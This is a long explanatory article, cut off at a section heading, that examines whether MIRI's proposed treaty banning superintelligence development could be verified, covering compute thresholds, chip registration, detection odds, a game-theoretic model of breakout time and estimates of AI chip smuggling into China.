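# Could a global ban on building superintelligence be verified? Objections to MIRI's proposal

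## What the ban would forbid and what inspectors would have to check

Superintelligence means AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, though many AI companies name something like it as their goal. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, proposed an international agreement to prevent companies from building it. A coalition of states led by the United States and China would halt large AI training runs and research that makes training more efficient, possibly for decades.

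Whether such a halt is a good idea depends mostly on how dangerous superintelligence would be, but whether anybody could verify it depends on how many chips a dangerous project needs, how well a government can hide a data centre, and how soon a rival would notice. Someone's view of the danger therefore doesn't determine whether they think inspectors could police the ban.

### From the book to a worldwide halt

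The argument behind the proposal comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president. Engineers create a modern AI system by running an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will try to do in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence made this way would almost certainly pursue aims its makers did not choose, would take the resources people need, and would leave nobody alive. They are worried about hypothetical systems. As the national-security site Lawfare noted, they are not concerned about any kind of AI that exists today, so the later agreement lets people keep using existing models.

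If one developer anywhere could kill everyone by building superintelligence, a halt that binds only the cautious countries fails. MIRI's researchers roughly estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

Yudkowsky and Soares would enforce the halt by limiting hardware. Most AI work runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs, and their book suggests a limit of eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. Anyone who kept nine in a garage without monitoring by an international authority would be breaking the law. Transformer's *Book Review* called the book's remedies draconian, and Asterisk's *More Was Possible* compared the limit with the tens of thousands of GPUs in a leading company's training run.

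That gap is deliberate. The limit of eight chips is a safety margin and doesn't imply that a ninth would be dangerous. A page on the book's website, headed *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, argues that nobody knows how large a data centre has to be before it becomes risky, and that a limit set too low would hamper a few people's projects while one set too high would kill everyone. Nine of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard AI chip of that generation, would have cost at least $270,000, so the rule would affect few individuals.

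### The text of November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, puts the proposed ban into treaty language. It has fifteen articles with commentary and raises the chip limit from eight to 16. The higher limit also appears in an earlier text on the book's website, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, where a footnote describes 16 as twice the book's "clearly-safe limit" but likely still safe "for some time yet". The website's introduction to that draft describes it as a starting point by people who are not policy experts.

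The earlier text had the same limits on training but different institutions. It set up an International Superintelligence Agency under a 15-seat council that decided by majority vote, and a developer who reported a medium-sized training run could proceed if the agency did not respond within 30 days. The November text gives the decisions to the United States and China, and requires written approval from both countries' inspectors before such a run can start.

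Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a shorter version under the same title in conference proceedings in July 2026. It has the same thresholds and overall verdict but omits the treaty text, which is in the longer version. It also adds a paragraph about a public statement from late 2025, in which tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be developed safely.

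### What the agreement counts

The agreement restricts training and allows inference on existing models to continue under supervision. Training creates or changes a model. Chips process very large amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is the use of a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question, and does not change the parameters. Under the agreement, training includes the first long run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward), but not writing better prompts for a finished model.

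The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, it performs. One FLOP is a single operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers of the kind computers use for decimals. The totals are large enough to be written as powers of ten, such as 10^24, which is a one followed by 24 zeros. Developers can do the same arithmetic faster at lower precision, which means using fewer binary digits per number. The agreement counts either the operations as performed or their equivalent at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher, so that developers can't shrink the official total by lowering precision.

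A chip's speed is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second. The agreement expresses it in H100-equivalents, based on the Nvidia H100's 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Memory and other features also matter for AI work, but Scher and colleagues judge that they matter less than speed. They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can predict that before training it, so they chose to limit the amount of computation used to train it instead.

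| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Any run up to 10^22 FLOP | Free, with no report or approval |
| New model, above 10^22 and up to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, approval by US and Chinese inspectors on site, approved methods only |
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold) | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^22 and up to 10^23 FLOP | Same reporting and approval as for a new model |
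| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

The line at 10^22 FLOP is the Monitored Threshold. All these limits are low by 2025 standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the Strict Threshold. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a plain-language account of the agreement, cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. Scher and colleagues set the line below the level they expect to be dangerous because training methods keep improving, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP some years from now could be far more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2025.

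The agreement sets a tighter limit on further training because existing models will remain available. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and their developers have publicly released the parameters of many of them. A treaty cannot recall those files, but it can try to deny people the hardware for a large modification. The agreement therefore counts any training on a model that predates it as further training, subject to the limit of 10^23 FLOP.

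The text defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but inspectors would never have to apply this definition. Any unauthorised development beyond the limits automatically counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would only have to count chips and operations and read training code. This makes the rules much easier to check, but it also forbids a good deal of harmless work.

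### Who decides and what states must do

An Executive Council governs the agreement and acts only by consensus. Its first members are the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council tracks chips, supervises inspections and proposes changes to the thresholds. In an emergency, the Body's Director-General can change a threshold immediately, but either country can veto the change, and it lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

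The Council also approves challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected undeclared site at another party's request. Under the consensus rule, the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The agreement partly addresses this by committing both countries to run independent verification efforts with their own intelligence services and forbidding interference with those efforts. The earlier draft let a majority of its 15-seat council approve a challenge inspection.

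The heaviest duty on governments concerns covered chip clusters, which the agreement defines as sets of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work on a job together. Three ordinary servers in one building, with eight H100s each, are enough to make a covered cluster. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each government must find all such clusters on its territory, move them into declared facilities, and submit a register of the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days.

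Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small collections might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Moving any chips requires 14 days' notice and the Technical Body's approval. A broken chip stays registered as working until the Technical Body has certified its destruction. Otherwise, owners could easily get working chips off the register by reporting them as broken.

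Under the same system, inspectors would track new chips through fabrication, assembly, sale and installation. A factory where such tracking is not feasible would have to stop making AI chips. States outside the agreement could not normally buy the chips or the machines that make them.

Operators of declared facilities accept continuous verification of what their chips are doing. If the Technical Body cannot get enough assurance about a group of chips, the operator must switch them off. For a training run above the Monitored Threshold, the developer hands over the code and an estimate of the total FLOP and gives inspectors supervised access to all the data. The Technical Body can ask for copies of the model as it develops and order a pause if the results look worrying.

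### Why 16 chips

The chip limit and the training limits have to be set together, because sets of chips small enough to escape registration must also be too slow to do much harm. A training run's duration is its total FLOP divided by the number of operations the chips complete each second. An H100 working at 8-bit precision performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second, twice its 16-bit speed. Chips spend part of a real training run waiting for data or for one another, so Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation, or about 990 trillion operations a second per chip.

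Sixteen such chips complete about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP takes 7.3 days and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about two years. Scher and colleagues call their assumptions "realistic but optimistic", meaning optimistic about the speed a developer could reach. Both times double at 16-bit precision with the same utilisation.

The same division gives the times for other cluster sizes:

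| H100 chips | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (the book's limit) | 14.6 days | 146 days | 4 years |
| 16 (the agreement's limit) | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 11.7 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 11.7 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |

Larger clusters would do somewhat worse than this in practice, because keeping thousands of chips equally busy is harder than keeping 16 busy, but the orders of magnitude still hold. Training a forbidden new model takes two years of uninterrupted work with 16 chips, which Scher and colleagues call "somewhat impractical", but less than two weeks with 1,000. An inspector who visits a suspected site of 10,000 chips once a month could easily arrive after the run is over.

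Crossing the Strict Threshold, however, falls far short of building a superintelligence. The limit is deliberately below the danger level, and nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take. If it took 10^25 FLOP, 16 chips would need 20 years and 1,000 chips about four months. The table shows how long it would take to break the rule, which is only a lower bound on how long it would take to benefit from breaking it.

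The 16-chip threshold would make a forbidden new model very slow to train on undeclared chips, but forbidden further training of an existing model would remain feasible. A set of 16 H100s, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025 and would not have to be declared, could exceed the limit on such training in 73 days. The ban would still apply, but because nobody would be monitoring the chips, enforcing it would depend on informants and police work.

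The book's lower limit of eight chips would double all the times given for 16, but it would also give inspectors more places to find and watch. MIRI likens a 16-chip cluster to the equipment of a well-funded university lab. Scher and colleagues expect even the 16-chip limit to be hard to enforce, and they chose it partly because lower limits become steadily less feasible. They would let the Technical Body cut it to eight later.

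### Five things a verifier has to establish

"Is the ban being kept?" breaks down into several narrower questions, and good evidence on one of them can leave another wide open.

- Where the existing chips are. New chips will soon outnumber old ones, but Scher and colleagues insist on finding the old ones anyway, because the risk comes from the absolute number of unwatched chips and not from their share of the world's total.
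- What new chips factories are making, and where each one goes. The supply chain is narrow. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. China has an emerging supply chain of its own.
- What the known chips are doing. The same hardware can serve a permitted chatbot or train a forbidden model, so a complete register says nothing about compliance until someone also checks the work, by methods that range from resident inspectors to rerunning a sample of the declared jobs.
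- Whether forbidden research continues. Better methods lower the amount of computing power a dangerous model needs, and every such gain makes the thresholds less protective, so the agreement also bans research of that kind.
- Whether anything is hidden, such as a data centre missing from the register or a secret government project that draws on chips and researchers the inspectors have never seen.

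The inspectors' checks depend on one another. Inspectors cannot check what a chip is doing until they know where it is. Scher and colleagues point out that the owner of a chip inspectors haven't located could defeat remote monitoring by not installing the software update. If research continues in secret, ever smaller clusters become dangerous, so even accurate information about chips becomes less useful over time.

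The hardest part of verification is proving that nothing is hidden. Inspectors can compare what a declared site is said to contain with what is in the building, but no number of clean visits to declared sites shows that there are no undeclared ones. Confidence about that has to come from other evidence, such as satellite images, intercepted communications and insiders willing to talk, and it will never be complete. Scher and colleagues treat this as a significant challenge for their plan, and they concede that a government could sabotage the search for chips on its own territory.

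Even so, they believe the plan would be "technically sufficient" to hold off superintelligence "if implemented today". This is the drafters' own judgement, not the result of a test or simulation, and they add several caveats. The political will does not yet exist. While the chips exist, a state could abandon the agreement and race ahead before others can react. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might lengthen that race to a decade or more, but the world would lose the chips' legitimate uses. The plan also assumes that progress will keep requiring large amounts of computing power for training, and they saw early signs that this was changing, as developers began to get better results by using more computing power for inference.

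"Today" meant November 2025, and the verdict depends on a premise from August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance the creation of superintelligence just by being run. Once a model can do much of the work of AI research by itself, inference becomes dangerous too, and inspectors would have to judge what billions of permitted computations are for. Scher and colleagues say such controls would have to be more invasive than the ones they drafted.

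## How reliable and how fast verification has to be

Reviewers who call the ban unworkable usually do so in a sentence or two. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* is the bluntest: "A treaty cannot do the thing they ask." The reviewer, who has a background in academic social science and national security, compares the proposal with the Kellogg-Briand Pact, which outlawed war in 1929, and with the Baruch Plan, under which the United States would have destroyed its nuclear bombs after a United Nations commission took over supervision of all nuclear projects. In Asterisk, Clara Collier reports that mainstream AI safety organisations regard the chip limits as "policies that can't be implemented". Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that enforcing the ban would put the world on a "permanent wartime footing".

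None of these critics explains which inspection would fail, or why. As an argument about verification, their view needs two premises and a conclusion:

1. The ban works only if inspectors catch every dangerous violation in time.
2. Inspectors would miss some dangerous violations or find them too late.
3. Therefore the ban fails.

Supporters of verification accept a mild form of the second premise. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that all verification tools are imperfect and that states often have to combine them. How much the imperfection matters depends on the first premise, which sets the standard inspectors have to meet.

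### Finding out, discouraging and responding

Critics often conflate three things an agreement needs: verification, deterrence and enforcement. Harack and colleagues define verification as any process by which member states assess each other's compliance. Deterrence means giving a government reason to expect that cheating will leave it worse off. Enforcement is what the other parties do after they find a violation.

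The Kellogg-Briand Pact failed at enforcement. Anyone could see when one country invaded another, so better inspections would not have helped. The Baruch Plan never took effect, so nobody learned whether its inspectors could have found a hidden reactor. Both cases are good evidence that powerful states resist such limits and are slow to punish those who break them, but they are little evidence of whether inspectors would miss an illegal data centre. Reason's complaint also concerns enforcement, and it would apply even if inspectors never missed anything.

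MIRI's researchers also separate verification from enforcement. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the treaty proposal, Aaron Scher acknowledges that compliance would be hard to verify, and he discusses sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure as possible responses to violators. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares aim to deter evasion by making it "difficult and costly", and they don't promise perfect detection.

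A severe penalty can partly make up for weak detection, because a government may decide not to cheat even if its chance of being caught is modest. But deterrence may fail against a leader who believes that superintelligence would be safe and would make his country unbeatable, since he might accept almost any penalty. The other parties would then need to find his project and stop it.

### How much detection is enough

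Arms-control negotiators have long accepted less than perfect detection. Under the standard usually called adequate verification, a treaty is good enough if its parties can detect a significant violation early enough to respond and deny the cheater the benefit. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites as a precedent a 1989 US government assessment for the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The assessment separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether cheating would matter strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time.

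Under a treaty that allows two countries 1,000 warheads each, a country that hides five more has broken the treaty but hardly changes the balance between them, and the treaty can survive if inspectors miss the violation. If the country hides 500 more, inspectors need to find out before it can use them. Whether a violation is significant depends on how much damage it can do and whether the other side can repair that damage.

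If inspectors missed a project that built superintelligence, perhaps nobody could undo the harm. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that engineers can correct their mistakes before an AI is able to kill everyone, but that any failure after that point is final. The argument is about controlling AI, but it also applies to inspections. A country that discovers a rival's hidden missiles can build more of its own, but it may have no countermeasure left against an uncontrolled superintelligence. The risk of missing a violation also adds up over a ban that lasts decades. If ten governments or companies each tried to cheat once, and inspectors had a 95% chance of stopping each attempt, they would have only about a 60% chance of stopping all ten.

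The argument for a looser standard is that MIRI set the thresholds low. A project that crosses the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP in the first year of the ban will have used a third of the computing power that went into DeepSeek-V3, a model anybody can already download, so it will have gained very little from a serious violation. On the earlier assumptions about chip speed, 10,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours but need almost four months to reach 10^26 and more than three years to reach 10^27. If superintelligence takes that much computing power, inspectors who miss the first breach still have months or years to find the project.

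People disagree about how sudden the danger would be. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, doubts that there is a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and the first AI that puts the world past the point of no return. He was writing about whether engineers could learn to control AI step by step, but if he is right, a covert project would also pass through stages at which its systems were useful but not yet decisive. During those stages, its staff, its spending and perhaps its cyberattacks would give other governments more to notice.

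The strict standard applies to the completion of a superintelligence, and the looser one to the first illegal training run. This changes the critics' first premise, because inspectors don't have to catch every violation. They do have to be very likely to find any project heading toward superintelligence while someone can still stop it. That requirement is demanding, but inspectors get many chances to detect the same project.

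### Why absence is hard to show

Confirming a declaration is a limited task, because the inspector knows where to look and what should be there, and an honest operator has good reason to help. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 chips in one building but has secretly moved a tenth of them elsewhere. If an inspector picks 30 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance that all 30 are present is 0.9^30, or about 4%, so the inspector has about a 96% chance of finding at least one missing.

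A government falsely accused of running a secret data centre may struggle to prove its innocence, because it has no building to open to inspectors. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. One photograph of an illegal training cluster would prove the accusation, but no single piece of evidence could disprove it.

A search that finds no hidden site is still evidence that there isn't one, and that evidence is stronger the more likely the search was to find a site if one existed. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a country has a hidden site. Finding nothing should lower that estimate to about 11% if the search would find half of all such sites, to about 4% if it would find 83% of them, and to zero only if it would find every one.

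The available tools also differ between the two tasks. Harack and colleagues distinguish unilateral methods, such as satellite images and espionage, from cooperative methods, in which the inspected state tries to prove its compliance. Cooperative methods can provide most of the verification at declared sites. For hidden sites, a verifier depends much more on unilateral methods, which show broadly how a country is investing in chips and electricity but reveal little about what its computers are doing.

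Even the cooperative methods need preparation. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations if they adopted them today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Their estimate is for verification that also protects the secrets of the inspected companies and governments. In the meantime, MIRI's draft relies on cruder methods, such as resident inspectors and orders to switch chips off.

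### How weak checks add up

Several checks that are each unreliable can together catch most violations. Suppose five kinds of evidence could expose a hidden data centre: satellite images, electricity use, records of chip sales, intercepted communications and insiders who talk. Suppose each would expose 30% of such sites, and that the checks fail independently. A site would then have a 70% chance of escaping any one check, but only about a 17% chance (0.7^5) of escaping all five, so together the checks would catch about 83% of sites.

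| Independent checks, each catching 30% | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 9 | 96% |
| 13 | 99% |

The figure of 30% is invented for illustration, but the calculation shows why a critic can't show that the whole system would fail just by pointing out individual weaknesses, such as that satellites miss underground sites or that insiders often stay silent. It also shows that the last few percentage points are hard to gain, since going from 83% to 99% takes eight more checks of the same quality, and there may not be eight more to add.

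The calculation depends heavily on the checks being independent, and the inspected country's government can make several fail together. It may control the electricity statistics and the sales records, and it can imprison people who talk to foreigners. If it decides to cheat, it will interfere with all three checks at once. If it succeeds, only the satellites and the intercepts remain, and the combined chance of detection falls from 83% to 51%. If it has an even chance of succeeding, the overall chance of detection is about 67%.

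Adding the delivery records of a foreign chip factory would help much more than adding another record kept by the same ministry, because the cheating government can't rewrite the factory's records. If the government has defeated its three domestic checks, one more outside check of the same quality raises the chance of detection from 51% to 66%.

Cheaters also choose how to hide, so a check that catches 30% of all imaginable hidden sites might catch almost none of those that a competent intelligence service would build. An underground site with its own power supply is harder to find both by satellite and through electricity records, even if nobody has falsified anything. For both reasons, 83% is closer to an upper limit for five such checks than to a forecast.

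False alarms also accumulate. If each of the five checks has a 5% chance of pointing to an innocent country in a given year, there is a 23% chance that at least one of them will. Challenge inspections are meant to resolve such alarms, but if there are too many to resolve, the parties may start ignoring them.

### An agreement with a clock

Even reliable evidence is useless if it arrives too late to act on. Breakout time is the time from the start of a violation until the violator reaches the forbidden capability. The response window is the time other parties have to act between the start of a violation and the point where it becomes decisive. Verification is fast enough if they can detect the violation and respond to it within that window.

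In a paper dated November 2026, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, worked out how this window could shrink during a pause. His main test case is Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026 as *AI 2040* by the AI Futures Project, a group known for its AI forecasts. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They let AI improve in a controlled way until it reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, pause there, and resume in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and AI research becomes transparent.

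Gan's model has a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower begins to close the gap, but it has less and less left to copy. Catching up therefore takes longer than six months. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

ln(1 + u) / δ

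where δ is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month, and u is the ratio of copying to own research at the moment the leader stops. A six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time imply that u is about 3.9, which means that copying supplies roughly 80% of the follower's progress at first. Gan took the six months and the 12 months from the AI Futures Project and calculated the share of copying from them, so the 12 months are an assumption of the model and not one of its findings.

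If both countries pause, the gap between their AI systems stays the same, but each keeps installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speeds up with its square root, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has more chips with which to close the same gap. It needs 12 months to catch the leader if it cheats on the first day, but only 5.74 months if it waits until month 24. In the main version of the model, where the leader can restart as soon as it discovers the cheating, these catch-up times are also the leader's response window.

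The rest of the model concerns how much each country is willing to pay for monitoring. Gan values mutual restraint at 2.5 for each country, an open race at 1.0 for each, and a successful secret breakout at 3.2 for the country that cheats. A cheater caught in time falls back to the race and gets 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%, because a 32% chance of 1.0 and a 68% chance of 3.2 are together worth about 2.5.

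To keep the chance at 32% as the window shrinks, inspectors have to produce findings faster, which costs more. Each country gains 1.5 more from restraint than from racing, so it will not spend more than that on monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, the required monitoring exceeds this limit once the window falls below 6.89 months, at month 18.9.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter cheating | Value of restraint after paying for monitoring (racing = 1.00) |
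|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

At month 24 inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. A fixed deadline for finding violations fails for a similar reason. A one-year deadline would roughly match the window at the start. But if the follower began cheating at month 12 and inspectors found out ten months later, they would have met the deadline, but the follower would already have caught up.

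The cut-off date moves a good deal when Gan changes the assumptions:

| Change to the model | Last month at which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
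| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | Never |

In the case with cheaper monitoring, the model stops applying after month 31.8 of Gan's 36-month pause because a cheater could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart. This doesn't mean that cooperation breaks down then. The last row is more worrying for an agreement between near equals. The follower in that row would need only 4.4 months to catch up, which is too short for an agreement to start at the original monitoring cost, though halving the cost would let one start.

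### What the model implies for MIRI's ban

Gan calls the calibration illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and strategic control. When he replaces the game's mild risks with the much higher ones in the AI Futures Project's scenario, cooperation can be sustained only between months 6.1 and 10.4. He also assumes that being overtaken is decisive in itself, although in his calibration a leader that waited the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still finish the race first. The dates are therefore useless as forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The mechanism behind them is more solid, because a hidden project with more chips will generally finish sooner.

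How far the mechanism applies to MIRI's ban depends on the supply of chips, and MIRI's draft lets the coalition cap chip production. If the stock of chips stopped growing when the pause began, waiting would no longer help a cheater in this way. The follower would also need more than Gan's 12 months to catch up, because that figure counts chips the follower installs along the way. Even halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens the catch-up to 13.3 months.

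The draft also makes it harder for a cheater to use existing chips. Gan's follower cheats with its whole national programme, whereas a government under MIRI's rules would have to use chips that inspectors hadn't found or weren't watching. In Gan's model, a project with 1% of the follower's chips does research at a tenth of the speed. At that speed, the constant-speed formula gives a catch-up time of about 28 months instead of 12, if the project can still copy as easily as before. Registering chips would then delay a cheater even if it missed a few.

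The window can shorten even if chip production is capped. Supporters of a moratorium, writing in Persuasion, warn that better algorithms and hardware could within a few years leave inspectors so little to look for that monitoring fails.

In the model, inspections can deter cheating without being likely to catch it. At the beginning of the pause, an average of one finding every 31 months is enough to deter a calculating government, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Anyone who takes the book's warning literally would want much better odds. Catching 95% of attempts within the 12-month window would take about 0.25 findings a month, nearly eight times the deterrent rate and about four and a half times the most that Gan's countries would accept. They would accept more if they believed, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that a successful cheater would kill everyone, including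 itself, though a government that believed this would also have little reason to cheat.

### Leaving the agreement openly

A government that wants to race can do so openly, by announcing that it is leaving the agreement, sending the inspectors home and using its registered chips for training. Verification works in this case, because everybody knows about the violation on the first day, but the ban may still fail. Under the assumptions used earlier, 100,000 H100s would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days, so a state with large declared data centres could get further in two weeks than a small covert project could in years.

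Plan A considers the collapse of an agreement a larger danger than a covert project. It puts the chance that an international slowdown would collapse or seriously degrade within its first ten years at about 50%, against about 20% for a covert project that overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force the others to act. It expects a collapse to turn out slightly better on average than a successful covert project, but not by enough to change which danger is larger. These are personal estimates, and there is no comparable agreement to check them against. The two dangers are connected, because a government that can't tell whether its rival is cheating has a reason to leave first.

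Plan A aims to stop a country that leaves the deal from taking most of its chips with it. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. Neither country could defend these sites if the deal collapsed, so each would destroy its own chips before the other could seize them. Both would then rely on smaller reserves whose size they had agreed in advance. The plan depends on the demolition working at short notice, and on both governments agreeing to keep their most valuable machines next to a rival.

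Plan A needs such a remedy partly because it allows the stock of chips to keep growing. The extra computing power is meant to let developers use safer but less efficient methods, but Plan A acknowledges that it would also make a renewed race faster and more dangerous. The plan also pauses AI development at the level of top human experts, so a country that left at that point could immediately put those systems to work on AI research.

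MIRI's ban would stop AI development at a lower level of capability than Plan A, and a cap on production could limit the number of chips. A country that left the agreement would then have further to go to reach superintelligence and fewer chips to use, which would give the others longer to respond. But a halt may have to last decades, which gives it more time to collapse, and one of Plan A's authors considers a complete halt worse than Plan A for that reason. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, another reply on the team's behalf called a complete halt a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A.

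## Smuggled chips and chips nobody has recorded

A government that openly leaves the agreement takes chips that inspectors have already counted, but other chips may never be counted. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have probably brought in hundreds of thousands of them. The objection is that if American customs officers and prosecutors couldn't stop this, a register of the world's chips would be missing a large number of them from the first day.

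Scher and colleagues write that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have likely already been smuggled into China, but they show no calculation. Two research groups have tried to estimate the number from evidence.

### The size of the hole

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, extrapolates from known cases to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Its simulation, which repeatedly drew a random value for each uncertain quantity, gave a median of about 140,000 chips and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. On these estimates, smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training capacity that China acquired that year.

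Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimated in two ways how many chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025 (*Diversion and resale*, 2026). For the first estimate, its analysts added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, and got nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents (measured at 8-bit precision). They then lowered this total to account for allegations that may be false and raised it to account for smuggling that nobody has noticed. For the second, they multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles in a year, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass the sellers.

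| Epoch AI's estimate | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| From chips leaving legal channels | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| From chips on sale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median is about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the time and about a third of China's. Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that is detected. Nobody has measured this rate for chips, so Epoch AI based its central guess of 25% partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. If all 300,000 known chips went to China, the total smuggled would be 375,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 3 million at a rate of 10%.

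Two cases account for nearly 90% of the known chips. One is a criminal case over servers from the American company Super Micro. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centres. Epoch AI allows that none of the missing 50,000 may have gone to China. It also modelled its Chinese-side estimate on CNAS's, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent counts would be.

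Customs statistics offer a check that depends less on journalists. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap fits the other evidence of smuggling but doesn't prove it, since two countries can classify the same goods differently. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, reported in September 2026 that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China.

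### Two prosecutions

Court records give firmer numbers for a small part of the total. Alan Hao Hsu of Texas and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export in October 2025. They exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The US attorney called it the first conviction of its kind and said officers had stopped about $100 million worth of chips from leaving the country (KEDT, *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China*, 2025). Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI puts the number of chips that reached China at 1,776.

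The Super Micro case is far larger. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the company, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of American AI technology to China. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, pleaded not guilty, and the court set his trial for 2 November. The third defendant was still a fugitive in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself. The indictment gives a definite figure for only part of the alleged total, the $510 million worth of servers that reached China in April and May 2025.

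Both cases support the critics' argument about speed. According to the indictment, the Super Micro scheme began around October 2023, about 29 months before the charges became public. Officials knew earlier, because the Commerce Department had already put a hold on shipments to the company passing the servers on, but the scheme still ran for a long time compared with a response window of about a year.

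The indictment also describes a failed inspection in December 2025, when Sun allegedly helped stage dummy servers for a Commerce Department officer who had come to check on machines that were already in China. The same trick could fool inspectors under MIRI's agreement if they only looked at the equipment. They could defeat it by making the chips run a test calculation, which an empty casing couldn't do.

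### Chips sold before the agreement

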